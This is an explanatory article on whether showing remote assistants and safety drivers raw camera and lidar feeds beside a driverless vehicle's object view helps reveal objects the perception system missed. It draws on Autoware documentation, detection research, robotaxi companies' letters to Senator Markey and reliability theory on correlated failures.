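# Showing Operators Raw Sensor Feeds Beside the Automation's Object View: Does It Reveal What the System Missed?

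## What are the raw feed, the object view and an omission?

An automated vehicle carries cameras and usually lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its perception software turns their output into a record of the cars, people and other objects around the vehicle. People who supervise the vehicle, from a control room or the driver's seat, can look at the raw feed or the object view. The raw feed is the camera video or lidar points before the software has interpreted them as objects. The object view is a computer-drawn picture of the objects, classes and positions that the software reports. Some interfaces show both, so a person might spot something in the raw feed that the software missed.

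For example, a vehicle has stopped behind a delivery van on a two-lane street. Its camera video shows a bus coming the other way with two cars and a cyclist behind it, a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and a second pedestrian stepping into the road close to the van, half hidden by its open rear door. Steam is rising from a drain. The object view shows the same street from above, as a flat grey surface with the bus, the two cars, the cyclist and the pedestrian at the crossing. It shows a small unlabelled block over the drain, but nothing beside the van where the second pedestrian is.

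The computer draws the object view from the object list, which is the perception system's record of each detected object's class, position, size and velocity. A pedestrian the system misses is not on the list, so an operator cannot tell from the object view whether the road is empty or the system has missed someone. Raw video can show the pedestrian if the camera has a clear view and the figure is large and bright enough to make out, though fog or glare can hide the pedestrian from both the software and the operator. In principle, then, a raw feed is worth adding because it may show things the system failed to represent, which the object view cannot do.

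The video is "raw" only in the sense that no software has yet sorted its contents into objects. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) explains that a vehicle has to encode its sensor data before sending them over a mobile network. The operator's workstation then decodes the data and may modify them again for display.

### From the sensor to the screen

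Shi and colleagues divide an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the driving task, into three stages: sense, plan and act. The sense stage produces the object list, but not every design has one. *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle* (Feiler and Diermeyer, 2021) notes that end-to-end systems, which go from sensor data to driving commands without separate modules, generally offer no perception output that an operator could inspect or correct.

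The *Perception component reference implementation design* for Autoware, an open-source software stack for automated driving, describes the following path for an object in version 2.0.0, and the object can be lost at nearly every step.

1. The sensors record the street. An object beyond their range, or entirely behind something else, leaves no data, and the raw feed lacks it too.
2. One branch of the software strips out the lidar points that it attributes to the ground. Something low, such as a person lying in the road, could in principle go with them.
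3. Detectors search for objects. The default neural network, CenterPoint, covers a square that extends 76.8 m from the vehicle in each direction, gives every candidate a score and drops candidates that score below 0.35. A second method groups the points left over from step 2 into clusters.
4. Filters throw out detections that look spurious. One optional filter, which Autoware's *detected_object_validation* documents, rejects a detection with too few lidar points on it, ten by default. Another removes objects of unknown class outside the mapped lanes. Both exist to get rid of false positives, but a person half behind a van door returns few points, and a person on the pavement whom the software has registered only as an unlabelled cluster is outside the lanes.
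5. A tracker links detections from frame to frame, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. The defaults in Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* include a track lifetime of one second, and the tracker withholds "tentative" tracks, those with lower confidence. So an object can drop out because the detectors lose it for too long, or fail to appear because its track is not yet firm.
6. A prediction module adds the path that each tracked object will probably take, and the finished list goes to the planner.
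7. A display program draws the list. The plug-in that ROS Index's *autoware_perception_rviz_plugin* documents can draw the detected, the tracked or the predicted objects, so an object that the tracker discarded may appear in one version of the object view and not in another. It can also place a stock 3D model on each object according to its class. For cars it picks a saloon or an SUV from the ratio of height to length.

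Besides the object list, Autoware sends the planner the obstacle points from step 2, the states of the traffic lights and an occupancy grid, which is a map that divides the ground into cells and records which are free, occupied or blind spots. Lidar points from the person beside the van may therefore count as an obstacle and hold the vehicle back even if no detector recognised a pedestrian. If the object view shows only the list, it would then show the vehicle standing still before an empty road. An operator cannot tell from the view alone whether something missing from it is also missing from the other data the vehicle acts on.

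### Four ways for the picture to be wrong

An omission is a real and relevant object or signal that is absent from the object view, like the pedestrian beside the van. Engineers usually call an overlooked object a false negative. In a misclassification, the system detects an object but gives it the wrong class, such as labelling a pedestrian as a static object. A false positive is a reported object that does not exist, like the block over the steaming drain. In a position error, a real object has the right class but appears in the wrong place. Network delay can cause this, because the vehicle and the objects keep moving while the data travel. *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports that a system that compensates for this movement cut the median error in the distance ahead by up to about 65% relative to a comparison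 system.

Three of these errors leave something on the screen to be suspicious of. An omission leaves nothing.

Published counts of missed objects can include objects that the system detected but misplaced or misclassified. Researchers count misses by pairing each reported object with a real one that human annotators have marked, and the count depends on the pairing rule. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, allow a distance of 2 m between the two centres. A car that the system places 2.1 m off therefore counts as missed, although they note that a real planner could cope with the error. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, allow 3 m but also require the class to match, so a misclassified pedestrian can count as a miss too. In those cases an operator would still see a misplaced or mislabelled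 figure in the object view, which is much more useful than seeing an empty road.

The definition of an omission includes the word "relevant" because detectors miss many objects, and most of those misses are harmless. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, Kaul and colleagues calculated how hard the vehicle would have had to brake for each object that three perception pipelines missed. They found that 70% to 84% of the misses fell in their "safe" range, below 2 m/s². But a single miss can also be dangerous and barely change the overall score. In a scenario in *EPSM* (2025), the perception system fails to detect a vehicle that approaches an intersection from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed objects and false positives, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, which would normally be considered good perception.

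Some of these errors last many seconds. Kaul and colleagues show one pipeline that failed to match a real vehicle, almost directly ahead in the same lane, for about 16 seconds, and another that tracked a phantom object for 19 seconds.

### The detection threshold

Whoever configures the detector must choose a threshold for the score in step 3. Feiler and Diermeyer note that a lower threshold means fewer overlooked objects but more false positives, that a higher one has the opposite effect, and that no setting minimises both.

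As an invented example, suppose that on the street with the van the detector gives the bus a score of 0.93, the two cars 0.88 and 0.74, the cyclist 0.52, the pedestrian at the crossing 0.44 and the pedestrian beside the van 0.24. It also produces four candidates that are not road users: the steam at 0.47, and reflections at 0.31, 0.26 and 0.12. It produces no candidate for a child at the kerb, who is the seventh real road user.

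| Threshold | Real road users kept | Omissions | False positives | Share of reports that are real (precision) | Share of real road users reported (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The middle row shows the object view from the start of this section, with the steam drawn as a block and no pedestrian beside the van. Raising the threshold to 0.50 removes the block but also removes the pedestrian at the crossing. Lowering it to 0.20 restores the person beside the van but adds two more phantoms, and a vehicle that brakes for phantoms is hard to use. The child does not appear at any threshold.

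Real detectors behave like this on a larger scale, and a low threshold does not rescue them. Yatbaz and colleagues ran CenterPoint on 6,019 nuScenes frames with the threshold at only 0.1. They looked at a corridor reaching 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side, and in 918 frames, about 15%, the detector missed at least one road user there by their matching rule. Kaul and colleagues used the same threshold for three pipelines. CenterPoint, working from lidar, missed 3,554 cars and reported 40,172 false ones. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, reported only 3,440 false cars but missed 3,865. (The scores of different detectors do not mean quite the same thing, so this compares operating points and does not prove that one design is better.)

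Yatbaz and colleagues call a missed object "silent" because the planner gets no sign of it, and they tested several monitors meant to warn of such misses. They measured each by the chance that it ranks a frame with a miss above a frame without one, where guessing gives 0.5. The detector's own highest confidence score did a little worse than guessing, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to hold more objects and so more high scores. A screen full of confident detections is therefore poor evidence that the object list is complete. The best monitor, which uses the detector's internal activity over several frames, scored 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised an alarm on about 76% of the frames without one.

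### Who is looking, and how fast they must act

Remote assistance means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice from afar while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle from afar. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by how the vehicle uses the person's input. The person is assisting if the vehicle processes the input at the sense or plan stage, and driving if the input goes to the act stage. Someone using a steering wheel in the control room may therefore still be assisting, since the vehicle might treat the wheel's movements only as a hint about whether an object is safe to drive over.

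A remote assistant may see the raw feed, the object view or both, depending on the company's interface. Assistance is normally the least time-pressured of the three roles. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, read the SAE J3016 standard, the usual reference for such definitions, as placing no real-time requirement on it. However, when an assistant sends the vehicle somewhere it would not have gone by itself, the advice may lead the vehicle to disregard an object it had detected, and Shi and colleagues consider continuous monitoring necessary in that case.

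The standard also describes remote assistance as event-driven, meaning that a person helps when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage. But an omission does not itself trigger a request for help. Unless someone is already monitoring, an assistant will come across a missed pedestrian only when something else, such as the parked van, has prompted a request.

A remote driver works mainly from live video and must act in real time, with network delay added to human reaction time. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) names that delay and reduced situation awareness (how well a person perceives and understands the scene and foresees what comes next) as the main difficulties. The British standards body, BSI (2023), also counts people who monitor the road from out of sight as remote drivers, even if they never touch the controls,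 provided they must be ready for immediate, safety-critical intervention.

A safety driver sits in a test vehicle and must take over when the ADS makes a mistake. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January text of the state's revised rules, requires this person to monitor the road, supervise the ADS and be able to take over immediately. California adopted the revised rules in April, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The safety driver sees the street directly through the windscreen, which is better than any feed, and may also have an object view on a screen in the cab. There is little time to compare the two, because at 50 km/h the vehicle covers about 14 m every second.

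### Side by side, or one on top of the other

A side-by-side display puts the raw feed and the object view in separate windows or on separate screens. An overlay draws the perception system's boxes, colours or labels on top of the raw feed. Feiler and Diermeyer's experimental overlay projects the camera images onto a sphere around the vehicle and adds detected objects in blue, lidar points and occupied grid cells in red, and the planned path in white.

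The same omission looks different in the two arrangements. When the views are side by side, the pedestrian beside the van appears in the video but not in the object view. To find the error, the operator has to match figures between two pictures, often one from street level and one from above. In an overlay, the pedestrian appears without a box among other people and vehicles that have one. If the display includes lidar points, a small cloud of them may also appear with nothing drawn around it.

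## What do remote assistants see, and what can they correct?

Waymo, a robotaxi company, gives its remote assistants both live video from the vehicle's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it, according to its 2024 explainer *Fleet response*. Assistants can also rewind the feeds. That could help a good deal in finding objects the car missed, because a pedestrian now hidden behind a van may have been in plain view five seconds earlier.

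The explainer does not cover how Waymo arranges the two views. The company's patent application *User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (Winter and Nihalani, 2025) gives more detail, though companies patent many screens they never build. It describes near-live video from the vehicle's position, sometimes with a bird's-eye view. The software overlays this with the paths the vehicle could take, coloured by confidence, and the predicted movement of each nearby object, with a likelihood such as 90%. It can also choose a screen template to suit the situation and limit the options shown, so that one person can help more vehicles. Such a template probably saves time, but I expect it also draws the assistant's attention to the problem the vehicle has reported and away from the rest of the street.

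In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey wrote to Waymo and six other companies about their remote staff. None of his fourteen questions was about the displays these staff use, so most of what the replies disclose about them is incidental. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) covers the training, shifts and breaks of the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks but does not describe their screens, and neither does Nuro's reply describe those of its own staff.

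Zoox writes that its "tacticians" can see what the ADS sees and hears and what it intends to do. This could mean the camera video, which might show a pedestrian the ADS missed, or the objects the ADS has recognised, which would not. Zoox also mentions that a tactician's "visual or audio information" could be stale, which suggests a live stream of some kind. Motional says more clearly that its agents have access to the exterior sensors and cameras. The vehicle also sends them a proposed plan, but Motional does not mention showing them the detected objects. May Mobility mentions raw data only to say that it does not keep what it streams to its staff after the session. Tesla mentions video only in a list of the data it encrypts.

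The table below combines these replies with the follow-up answers on network delay in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | What its staff see | What they may do | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Live exterior video, 3D picture of what the car perceives, rewind | Answer questions, indicate closed lanes, propose a path | Median 150 ms (US staff), 250 ms (staff abroad) |
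| Zoox | What the ADS "sees, hears" and intends | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Exterior sensors and cameras, the vehicle's proposed plan | Approve the plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Raw data of an unspecified kind | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Tesla | Video; nothing else described | Give advice, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
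| Nuro | Not described | Give "limited, structured input" | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Not described | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |

Waymo, Motional, May Mobility and Tesla confirm that their staff receive some form of camera or sensor data, and Zoox's staff very likely do too. Only Waymo clearly describes an object view as well.

### Do any rules require a raw feed?

As described in the sources cited here, none of the American or European rules requires a company to show remote assistants the raw feed and the object view together. In the United States the choice seems to rest with the company, since Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. A new California law will require stronger operator support from 2028, but IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes it mainly as a response to robotaxis that obstruct emergency responders.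 The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) has published a voluntary best practice that separates advice to a computer driver from remote driving, as Koopman explains in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. Aurora's summary of it also lists guidance on training and on responding to a triggering event, but mentions no required display. Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, remote assistants are to be ready at all times and may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS suggests, change the route or order the vehicle to a safe stop. German law requires a "technical supervisor" for highly automated vehicles on public roads, and Schrank, Wilbrink and Oehl note that this person's judgement of the traffic depends heavily on the video stream. These European duties would be hard to carry out without some view of the street, but *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025),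 from Germany's federal road research institute (BASt), still lists workstation design as an open research topic.

### How many people, and how quickly they answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drive more than four million miles a week. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, or roughly 340 miles of driving for each hour an assistant is on duty, which is too much video for one person to check for missed pedestrians. The 70 also include a US team that deals with collisions, police and towing, and other assistants spend part of their time on jobs such as checking whether a car is clean.

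*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles by October 2026. With the same 70 people, each would cover 57 to 64 vehicles. The real ratio may differ, because Waymo told Markey that requests per mile were falling and that it would adjust staffing to match.

The network delays in the table are short. At 50 km/h, a vehicle moves about 2 m in 150 ms and 3.5 m in 250 ms. But the assistant also has to receive the request, look at the scene and enter an answer. Waymo's letter puts the average for the whole process only at "a matter of seconds", and the other six letters give no such figure. Waymo adds that it does not design these requests to help with real-time collision avoidance. So if a pedestrian steps out in front of a moving car, the help comes too late even if the assistant spots them immediately.

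All seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff step in, which makes it hard to judge how much of the driving any human sees.

The way companies measure their staff may also affect how thoroughly they look. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time an agent takes to connect and resolve a request. Neither company describes a score for noticing something the vehicle did not ask about. (Working conditions vary too: Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.)

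### What brings someone to the screen

At Waymo, the ADS sends a request, an available assistant answers it, and the assistant then returns to a pool. Assistants do not watch vehicles to spot when one needs help. At Tesla, software assigns each connection after the ADS or a passenger asks for help, so staff cannot connect to a vehicle at will. Aurora, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also describe help that the vehicle initiates. May Mobility's letter is less clear because it refers to the rate at which the company's team "initiates sessions", which could mean that staff sometimes start them or could just be loose wording.

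This arrangement works quite well for false positives. When the vehicle stops for an object that isn't there, it sends a request, and the remote assistant sees on the video that the street is empty. But missing a real object does not itself trigger a request, as noted in the previous section.

How often an omission goes unnoticed in this way depends partly on what triggers a request to a remote assistant. Waymo's vehicles send requests in ambiguous situations even if the ADS could confidently proceed, so a person may see a vehicle's video before it gets stuck. A company could also have its software send weak detections for review. On the invented street from the previous section, the detector drops every candidate scoring below 0.35. Suppose it now sends those between 0.20 and 0.35 to an assistant. It would send three: two reflections and the pedestrian beside the van, who scored 0.24. An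 assistant with a clear video could probably pick out the pedestrian. The child at the kerb produced no candidate, so this trigger would never prompt anyone to look for the child.

A monitor that estimates whether the detector has missed something could also send requests. But even the best monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested would send a small control room more false alarms than its staff could handle if it were set to catch nearly all the misses.

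Sending a request does not guarantee that a person will check the scene. According to Waymo, its automated driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent answers. The vehicle may therefore move on before anyone has looked at the scene properly, or at all.

When a person does answer, the request shapes what they look for. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes the sequence at a research workstation. A message appears with the words "Detection situation unclear". The operator accepts it, which makes them responsible for the incident, and clicks for details. The camera screens then show the current video, and another screen shows a map centred on the vehicle. The system prompts the operator to decide whether the vehicle can proceed. The operator allows it and goes through a pop-up check of the prerequisites,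 and the system marks the task as completed.

The operator might notice something the system missed, since the video is open and "can vehicle proceed?" is a question about the whole scene. But the message has already drawn attention to one unclear detection, and the easiest way to answer is to find that object, decide that it is harmless and click yes. Only experiments can show whether operators also check the rest of the picture.

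I would not read Zoox's letter as evidence that anyone there watches the video of moving robotaxis for objects that the system has missed. The letter states that the TeleGuidance department "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but it does not define this monitoring, and the same paragraph explains that tacticians are not "in the loop" until they receive a request from the ADS. The real-time monitoring that the letter does specify is of the staff. Zoox tracks how busy its tacticians are across its centres, so that it can bring in more people or take robotaxis out of service, and supervisors monitor how well the tacticians perform.

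A collision with a missed object can also bring an operator to the screen. Waymo designs its alerts to reach an operator about 100 ms after a collision, so that a person can confirm it. The video then helps the operator decide what to do next, but it comes too late to prevent the collision.

### Clearing an object that is not there

Most of the companies let their staff answer questions or suggest a path, and do not describe any way to edit the object list. Feiler and Diermeyer designed a tool for editing it, which they call perception modification. They argue that path suggestions often address the wrong fault. A planner usually searches all the free space for a route, so if it finds none where one exists, the error is probably in the perception data. A path drawn by a human does not correct that error, and the vehicle may still not drive through a falsely detected object.

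Their tool is for a vehicle that has stopped because of a false positive or a real but harmless object that the detector cannot interpret, such as packaging, a small branch or a steaming drain cover. An operator could use it on the steam in the invented street as follows.

1. The operator connects to the vehicle and sees the camera video, the detected objects, the occupancy grid, the vehicle's intended behaviour and its current path.
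2. In planning mode, the operator clicks on the ground around the steam. The clicks become the corners of a polygon, which marks that area as drivable.
3. A module between perception and planning finds the detections inside the polygon and tags them "ignored". It covers both the object list and the occupancy grid, since a phantom in either one can hold the vehicle back.
4. The planner calculates a new path from the modified data. The screen shows the path and the affected detections, while the vehicle stays where it is.
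5. If the result looks right, the operator presses a key to switch to driving mode, and the vehicle follows the new path.
6. The operator keeps watching the marked area and withdraws the polygon if the area stops being drivable. Feiler and Diermeyer want the vehicle's top speed restricted during this stage to leave time for that, but they do not propose a figure.

The operator is responsible only for the marked area. The vehicle still handles everything outside it, and does all the planning and driving.

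Feiler and Diermeyer tried this in a simulator with a simple planner that drove straight ahead and stopped for obstacles. They tested five cases: a false positive in the object list, one in the occupancy grid, one in both, one in the grid a metre in front of a real object, and a correct detection. The operator got the vehicle moving again when the stop was unnecessary and recognised when it was correct. These were feasibility tests, and the paper reports no group of participants, error rate or workload score. The setup also left out the mobile network, over which the perception data would have to travel twice. Feiler and Diermeyer expected less workload than with remote driving but left the measurement to others. Researchers in Karlsruhe have since compared the method's workload with that of two other kinds of remote assistance.

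None of the five cases included an omission, which I think is the most dangerous situation. Suppose the operator draws the polygon so large that it covers both the steam and the strip of road beside the van. The pedestrian there is not on the object list, and a few occupied grid cells may be the only thing keeping the vehicle from driving on. The tool would tag those cells "ignored" along with the steam. The preview in planning mode would show cleared cells and a smooth path, with no sign that some of the cells were a person. The object view would also omit the pedestrian, so an operator who relied on it would wrongly take it as confirmation that the cells could be cleared. Only the raw feed could reveal the mistake, and only if the pedestrian is visible in it.

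Clearing a real object that the system *has* detected is a more obvious mistake, since the object view would show it inside the polygon. If the operator clears it anyway, the planner ignores the object, and the main remaining protections are the slow speed and the operator's ability to withdraw the polygon.

It is unclear how often staff would need such a tool. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% now, because its vehicles have become better at changing lanes and going around obstacles. These figures are shares of remote interactions, so they don't show whether the number of wrong detections has fallen.

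### Adding one that is missing

The 2021 tool can only remove objects. Feiler and Diermeyer expect engineers to set a low detection threshold and have someone remove the extra false positives, but in the nuScenes figures above, some objects were still missed at a low threshold.

Robotics offers an example of the reverse, in which a person supplies an object that the machine has missed. Feiler and Diermeyer describe a 2011 system by Pitzer and colleagues in which a robot has to pick up a particular object. If the robot cannot find it, a person selects it on a monitor, and the robot uses that information to pick it up. The robot can detect the failure and request help because it has a specific object to look for, whereas an automated vehicle has no list of the pedestrians it should find on a street.

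More recent designs for vehicles give the operator a wider choice. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) presents an interface in which the operator can select an object, label it as free space, a static object or a dynamic object, and attach further information to it. The operator could use this to correct the label of a pedestrian whom the system has classed as a static object. It may help less when the system has missed the pedestrian entirely, depending on what the operator can click. If the scene consists only of objects that the vehicle has reported, the operator has nothing to select, but if the operator can click on the video or on raw lidar points, the same menu could in principle create a new object.

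Kerbl and Diermeyer (2026), in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely*, present an extension of perception modification and a proof of concept. An earlier paper from the same Munich group, *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), lists what an extended version could let an operator change: further properties of an object, the detailed road map, the drivable space and the predicted movements of objects. Changing an object's class would correct a misclassification. Reducing the drivable space could keep a vehicle away from a missed pedestrian without adding the pedestrian to the object list. That may be good enough for a stationary hazard, but if the pedestrian is walking, it is a poor substitute for adding them to the list, because the blocked area does not move with them.

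Waymo's published tools allow something similar indirectly. An assistant who sees a person beside the van can mark a lane as closed or propose a path that leaves more room. The patent application goes a little further and lets the operator modify or suppress the predicted movement of a nearby object, though again only if the system has already detected that object. None of the seven companies describes a control that lets staff tell a vehicle there is a pedestrian where it has detected nobody.

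### When the vehicle may refuse

All seven companies say the ADS can reject unsafe advice. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Motional's vehicle will not proceed if its system detects an object in the planned path, whatever the agent has suggested. Waymo says it checks this behaviour in every software release. In an example it gives from a video, an assistant suggested a route, and the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route.

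The ADS's ability to refuse advice protects against an assistant who overlooks something or works from an old picture. But the ADS judges the advice with the same perception system that may have caused the problem. Suppose an assistant fails to notice the pedestrian beside the van and proposes a path around it. If the ADS has detected the pedestrian, it can refuse. If it has not, only other data, such as the lidar points in the grid, could stop the vehicle. Senator Edward J. Markey's office doubts the companies' assurances for a related reason, citing a Waymo vehicle that passed a stopped school bus after remote staff gave it incorrect information.

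The vehicle's power to refuse instructions also conflicts with the assistant's power to correct it. If the vehicle always refuses to drive through an object it has detected, no assistant can get it past a phantom, but if it gives way whenever a person insists, a careless person can send it into something real. Feiler and Diermeyer give the human the final decision inside the polygon. The companies give it to the ADS, and they do not explain in their letters what happens when an assistant reports from the video that a detected object does not exist.

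Two of the companies have a last resort, for use at very low speed, that relies more on the human. A specially trained Waymo agent can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. If other options have failed and the ADS grants access, Tesla staff can take direct control of a stationary or nearly stationary vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph, which is remote driving in the sense used here. Tesla lists several limits, including checks on the connection and the vehicle's condition, but does not mention whether the car will still brake for an obstacle. If it will not, the person has to spot every obstacle on the video while the car moves at up to 4.5 m per second.

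## How independent of the perception system is a person watching its sensors?

A remote assistant who checks the video for pedestrians the software missed is a second observer of the street. This helps most if the person and the software rarely miss the same things, so it matters how much they have in common.

A person has *independent interpretation* if they decide for themselves what an image contains, and *independent sensing* if the image comes from different sensors than the ones the software uses. Someone watching the vehicle's own cameras has independent interpretation but not independent sensing. They may recognise the half-hidden figure beside the van from a shoulder and a shoe, even though the detector gave it a score of only 0.24. But if the van hides the whole person from the camera, the viewer can't see them either. A safety driver, who looks through the windscreen, has independent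 sensing as well, although fog and parked vans can still block their view.

A person is more independent of the perception software when they watch a sensor it doesn't use. The CenterPoint detector in the earlier examples works from lidar, so camera video is separate evidence about what it missed. Many systems combine cameras with lidar, though, so a person watching the video sees some of the data the software has already used.

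### What hides an object from both

| Cause | Effect on the camera image | What might still show the object |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Something solid blocks the line of sight | An earlier frame, or a sensor elsewhere on the vehicle |
| Darkness | Dark clothing blends into a dark background | Lidar, which supplies its own light, or radar |
| Glare | Low sun or headlights wash out part of the picture | Lidar, radar or a camera facing another way |
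| Fog, heavy rain, dust | Contrast fades with distance | Radar |
| Dirty lens | Dirt blurs or blocks a patch of the picture | A camera with an overlapping view |
| Limited range | A distant person covers very few pixels | A closer look, once the vehicle has moved up |

One advantage people do have in these conditions is that they can often tell when they can't see. A smear on a lens stays still while the street moves past, and most people would recognise it at once. An assistant who notices the smear can refuse to approve a path even without knowing what the smear hides. Feiler and Diermeyer's design relies on this ability by making the operator responsible for recognising when an occlusion or blind spot rules out a safe decision.

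The software may also have better information than the person. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes radar as working in the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes a hypothetical dark, wet street where a Waymo's lidar and radar detect pedestrians whom human drivers might struggle to see. A Tesla Cybercab on the same street has only cameras, so someone watching its video would have the same kind of evidence as its software. But someone watching only the Waymo's video would have less evidence than its software, and might dismiss a real pedestrian in the object view as a phantom because the road looks empty. In the dark, an object's absence from the video is therefore weak evidence of a false positive.

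### What only the person loses

The video loses information on its way to the control room, so the operator usually has a worse picture than the software on board.

Suppose a camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 90°. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 m tall, standing 60 m ahead, covers about 8 by 27 pixels. If the vehicle shrinks the image to a third of its width to save data, the operator sees a figure of about 3 by 9 pixels, while the detector can still use the original. Compression then discards fine detail and faint contrast, which are most of what distinguishes a dark coat from a dark wall behind it.

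A low frame rate makes movement harder to see. At 10 frames per second, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between frames, so the whole street shifts abruptly in the video and a pedestrian's small movement is easy to miss. A narrow field of view is a more basic problem. An operator who has only the front camera open cannot see a cyclist coming up from behind, even if the software is using every camera on the car.

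Network delay means the operator sees out-of-date video. Majstorović and colleagues describe one remedy, a predictive display that shows where the vehicle and the moving objects around it probably are now. This helps with steering but makes the operator more dependent on the perception system. The software can only predict new positions for objects the system has detected, so a missed pedestrian would at best stay where the old video shows them.

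### What lidar points add

Raw lidar shows where solid things are. Its points give distance and size directly, don't depend on daylight, and can show that something is standing on the road even if no detector has recognised it. Video doesn't measure distance directly, and a flat poster of a person can look much like a real one, but video is far better for showing colour, signs, gestures and the direction someone is looking.

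Untrained people will probably find lidar points hard to read, mainly because distant objects return so few. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. A pedestrian 10 m away returns about 350 points, which look recognisably human. At 50 m the same pedestrian returns about 15, in five rows of three. A litter bin or a signpost might return a similar cluster.

The points also lack the surfaces and shading that people use to recognise things. The background shows through objects in front of it, and the colours on the screen usually stand for height or signal strength. An area without points may be empty, or it may lie behind something that blocked the beams. Combining several lidar sweeps fills in stationary objects but smears anyone who is walking. Operators can learn to read these displays, but only with practice that everyday life doesn't provide, whereas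 almost everyone can already read a video of a street.

### How often both miss the same object

Let *m* be the chance that the system misses a relevant object in a given scene, and *h* the chance that the person misses it. Both vary from scene to scene. Assume that within any one scene the two misses are independent, so that the chance of both is *m* times *h*. The average over all scenes, written E, is then:

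E[mh] = E[m]E[h] + Cov(m,h)

The covariance, Cov(m,h), is the average of (m − E[m])(h − E[h]). It is positive if scenes that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the person, and negative if the person tends to find those scenes easier than usual.

In this invented example, each scene has one relevant object. Nine in ten scenes are easy, and the rest are hard because of darkness or fog.

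| Scenes | Share | m | h | System misses, per million scenes | Both miss, per million scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| All | 100% | 0.00109 | 0.095 | 1,090 | 504.5 |

If the misses were independent overall, both observers would miss the object in about 0.000104 of scenes (0.00109 × 0.095). The actual figure is about 0.000505, nearly five times as high. The difference, about 0.000401, is the covariance between their misses.

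The conditional miss rate is the share of the system's omissions that the person also misses. Here it is 504.5 out of 1,090, or about 46%, although the person misses only 9.5% of objects overall. The conditional rate is higher because 92% of the system's omissions occur in hard scenes, where the person misses half of all objects. A company that tested its operators on ordinary footage would measure the 9.5% rate and might expect them to catch about 90% of the system's omissions, but they would catch only about 54%.

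The result depends heavily on why the hard scenes are hard. Suppose the same detector struggles with people who look unusual, such as someone carrying a mattress in daylight, and a person watching the feed overlooks them only 2% of the time. The detector and the person then both miss about 25 objects per million scenes, and the conditional miss rate falls to about 2%. The covariance is now negative, so the person catches more of the detector's misses than they would if the two erred independently. If half the hard scenes are dark and half contain unusual-looking people in plain view, the conditional miss rate is about 24%. Published miss rates for the detector alone would be the same in all three cases.

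### Where the formula comes from

The formula comes from research on computer programs. Engineers who wanted very reliable software sometimes had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review a well-known test of this idea by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that took the majority answer of three versions were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

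Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 how program versions written by teams that never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and most teams will get those wrong. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an invented example in which a version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such versions failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

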